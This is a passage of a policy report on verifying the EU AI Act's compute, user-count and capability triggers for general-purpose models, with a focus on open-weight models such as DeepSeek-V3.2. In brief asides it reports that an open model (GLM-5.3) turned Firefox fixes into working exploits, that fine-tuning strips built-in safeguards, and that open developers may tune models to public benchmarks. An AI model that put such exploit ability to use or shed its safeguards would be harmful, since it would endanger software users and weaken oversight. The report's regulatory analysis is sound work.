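The reported total would mean that the chips ran at about 15% of their rated speed. At a more typical 30%, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The gap would justify asking for the detailed logs, but it wouldn't prove the report false, since the run might have failed repeatedly or the chips might have spent time on something else.

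This check depends on the provider's figures for chips and hours. The cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm those figures, but Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider and doesn't mention cloud companies. A developer with its own data centre may have no outside record of the run except its electricity use. The Commission can check a test result more easily than a compute figure, because it can access the model and run the test again.

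An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 addressed this problem. Its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three AI policy or safety groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

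The Commission has begun to build that capacity for tests. It is setting up secure environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise. A call for outside technical help includes work on evaluating AI agents, according to another European Commission page. The AI Office has also published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence outside testers should have. None of these measures would verify a compute total, so that half of the letter's request remains unmet.

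The Commission can learn of unreported models through the separate channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. A whistleblower who worked on a training run could be the best source on compute. Outside estimates are less useful near the threshold.

For example, whether DeepSeek had to notify the Commission about DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends on how much compute the company used for fine-tuning. DeepSeek knows that figure, but the Commission would have to ask for it.

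## What can be counted when model weights are public

DeepSeek can tell the Commission how much compute it used to train V4-Pro, but not how many people use the model. It has published the weights (the model's parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without telling the company.

Public weights weaken every trigger that depends on use. DeepSeek can count the people who use its own app and API, but each cloud company that hosts the model sees only its own customers, and someone who runs a copy at home reports to nobody. As a result, no one has complete records of users, inference volume or compute per task. Fine-tuning compute is also hard to track, because a company can modify a downloaded copy without telling the original developer.

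### What is known about the use of one model

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model released in December 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 16 million downloads of it from Hugging Face by 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total among models with more than 250 billion parameters. The report counts any request for the model's files as a download, including repeated requests from automated software tests.

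| Measure | Figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 16 million by 23 May 2026 | Copies from other sites, and all use after the download |
| Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 31.1% in January 2026, for all of DeepSeek's models together | DeepSeek's own app and most other hosts |
| Derived models | No separate figure | Modified copies that nobody publishes |
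| People using it | No known total across hosts | |

Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. DeepSeek's V3.2 did poorly by that standard in the months after its release, but in January DeepSeek's models handled more open-model traffic on OpenRouter than any other developer's.

The gap between downloads and tokens is wider when model families are compared. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, at least five times DeepSeek's total, and accounted for 69% of new derived models in February. On OpenRouter, however, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens in January and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Chinese developers together had 72.7%, which leaves at most 14.4% for Alibaba, less than half of DeepSeek's share. The ratio of Qwen to DeepSeek is therefore at least ten times higher in downloads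 than in tokens. Xiaomi's share came from a single model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which had been out for about a month and had no comparable number of downloads.

Counts of the same quantity can differ. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448. Some of the difference may come from models on other sites, but Alibaba also has an interest in reporting a high number.

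Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures are strongly correlated and show the same broad trends. That is enough to follow the shift from American to Chinese models, as they do, but a legal threshold needs a number for one model, such as how many people in the EU used V3.2 last month. No measure in the table shows this, and OpenRouter can't supply such a number because its customers are unusual. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz, an investor, puts open models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed, but he also says they are still only a fraction of all inference.

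### Is private use too small to matter?

Röttger and colleagues leave private users out of their count because they assume there are too few to matter and think it impractical to make individuals report.

The 2026 evidence supports the assumption that nearly everyone who uses a large model has to do so through a host. Models with more than 70 billion parameters made up 3% of this year's downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's summary of other people's data. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 250 billion parameters needs about 125 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have. For five million people in the EU to run V3.2 at home, almost one in three of its downloads would have to come from a different person in the EU. Adding up hosts' reports should therefore work reasonably well for large models.

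The assumption is much less certain for small models. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, with about two billion parameters, had 206.8 million downloads by May 2026. If one download in 41 came from a different private user in the EU, the model would have five million private users there. It is unclear whether automated downloads account for nearly all of the total. The number of Hugging Face pages offering models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, grew by 464%, compared with about 16% for pages associated with two common developer tools. This shows that more files are available, not how many people run them, and there appears to be no published count of private users.

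Small models may also run inside phone apps, entirely on the phone. The maker of such an app with ten million users may know how many people installed the app but not how many use the model. Röttger and colleagues would presumably want the maker to report, since it makes the model available, but their counts depend on requests that the maker never receives.

Their assumption also fits only one of the two reasons for regulating a model. Bias does more harm as more people use a model, so a few thousand private users add little harm, but one private user can be enough for a cyberattack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its delivery to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the model turned fixes into working attacks on six releases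 for roughly $1,000 each. *Beyond Training* finds that platforms' controls become less effective once a model runs outside commercial providers, and that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into the model.

### The developer or the host

Lawmakers can place duties on an open model's developer, which can't see most of the use, or on its hosts, which didn't build it. OpenAI was able to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran the service. A developer that finds the same fault in an open model can publish a better version, but each host and private user decides whether to switch.

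Hosts can count users, block abusive customers and stop offering a faulty version. But they didn't choose the training data, and many are too small to test a model for dangerous abilities. Customers may also leave a host with strict rules for one abroad, or run the model on their own machines. Samar Ansari's survey describes similar arguments that highly capable open models make it partly obsolete to regulate through a few cloud companies, and that restricting access to open models without controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

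Companies and individuals who modify a model are a third possible target. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who would try duties for the original developer and voluntary guidance before regulating modifiers directly. That order is sensible, partly because modifiers are hard to find. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of downloads from its site are of models made by individuals or scattered groups with no clear geographic base.

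The AI Act places the duties for a model mainly on its developer. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from informing companies that build on the model. If the model has systemic risk, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

These duties are much less effective if they begin after the weights are published. The developer can still run tests, but it can't add safeguards to other people's copies, and it can report only the incidents it hears about. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. If the Commission asked a provider to withdraw an open model, that would stop the provider's own service and might persuade large hosts to remove the model, but it wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

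The designation criteria in Annex XIII also fit open models badly. They include the numbers of registered business users and registered end-users, but a person can often download a model's files without registering with its developer. The Commission would have to rely on registrations with hosts, and the Act doesn't specify whether those count.

### What works before publication

Training compute and capability tests don't depend on who uses the model, so publishing its weights doesn't weaken them as triggers. Publication can also make them easier to check. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from published details of its size and training data, as they can for V4-Pro, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a capability test.

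However, many strong open models fall below the EU's compute threshold. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An asterisk marks a compute figure that Epoch calls speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
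| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 * | 150.0 |

V3.2 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. It used perhaps a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and came within four points of GPT-5's score, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Like DeepSeek-R1, all three open models are below the threshold, so their developers have no duty to test them for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates the models.

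Caputo expects most classifications under Article 51 to be based on the compute threshold in practice, because it is unambiguous and the AI Office can't evaluate every model. He thinks this works while a few known companies lead the field, but less well as more companies reach the frontier. Published weights help more companies get there, since they can start from someone else's model.

The triggers should therefore apply in order, starting with training compute, which the developer knows before the model exists. Capability tests should come next, before the developer publishes the weights. Counts of users and inference compute can follow for hosted services, where someone can still act on the result. A regulator that gets the order wrong loses some time with a closed model, but with an open one it may lose the only chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

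This also suggests a lower compute threshold for models that a developer intends to publish, at least for a duty to test them. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover all three open models in the table. It would also cover many harmless models, so the duty should end if the tests find nothing dangerous. Ideally, testers would also fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, because a user could do the same after publication.

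### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed models. For each day, it found the open model with the highest Capabilities Index score and the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. If the open model has to match the closed model's score outright, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

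Estimates for hacking are similar or slightly longer.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, using GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, using GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

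Open models may lag closed ones by more than Epoch's four months. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. It also notes that the gap could be overstated if testers run open models through outside hosts that make them perform worse.

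These estimates suggest that regulators may have four to eight months between a closed model passing a dangerous-capability test and the release of an open model with the same ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open model with similar hacking skills in October or November. This is only a rough guide, because AISI counts Mythos among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, so open developers may need longer to match it.

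A regulator could use those months to prepare tests for open models and to help likely targets fix their systems. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. A critic quoted in the article responds that attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The article also says that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.
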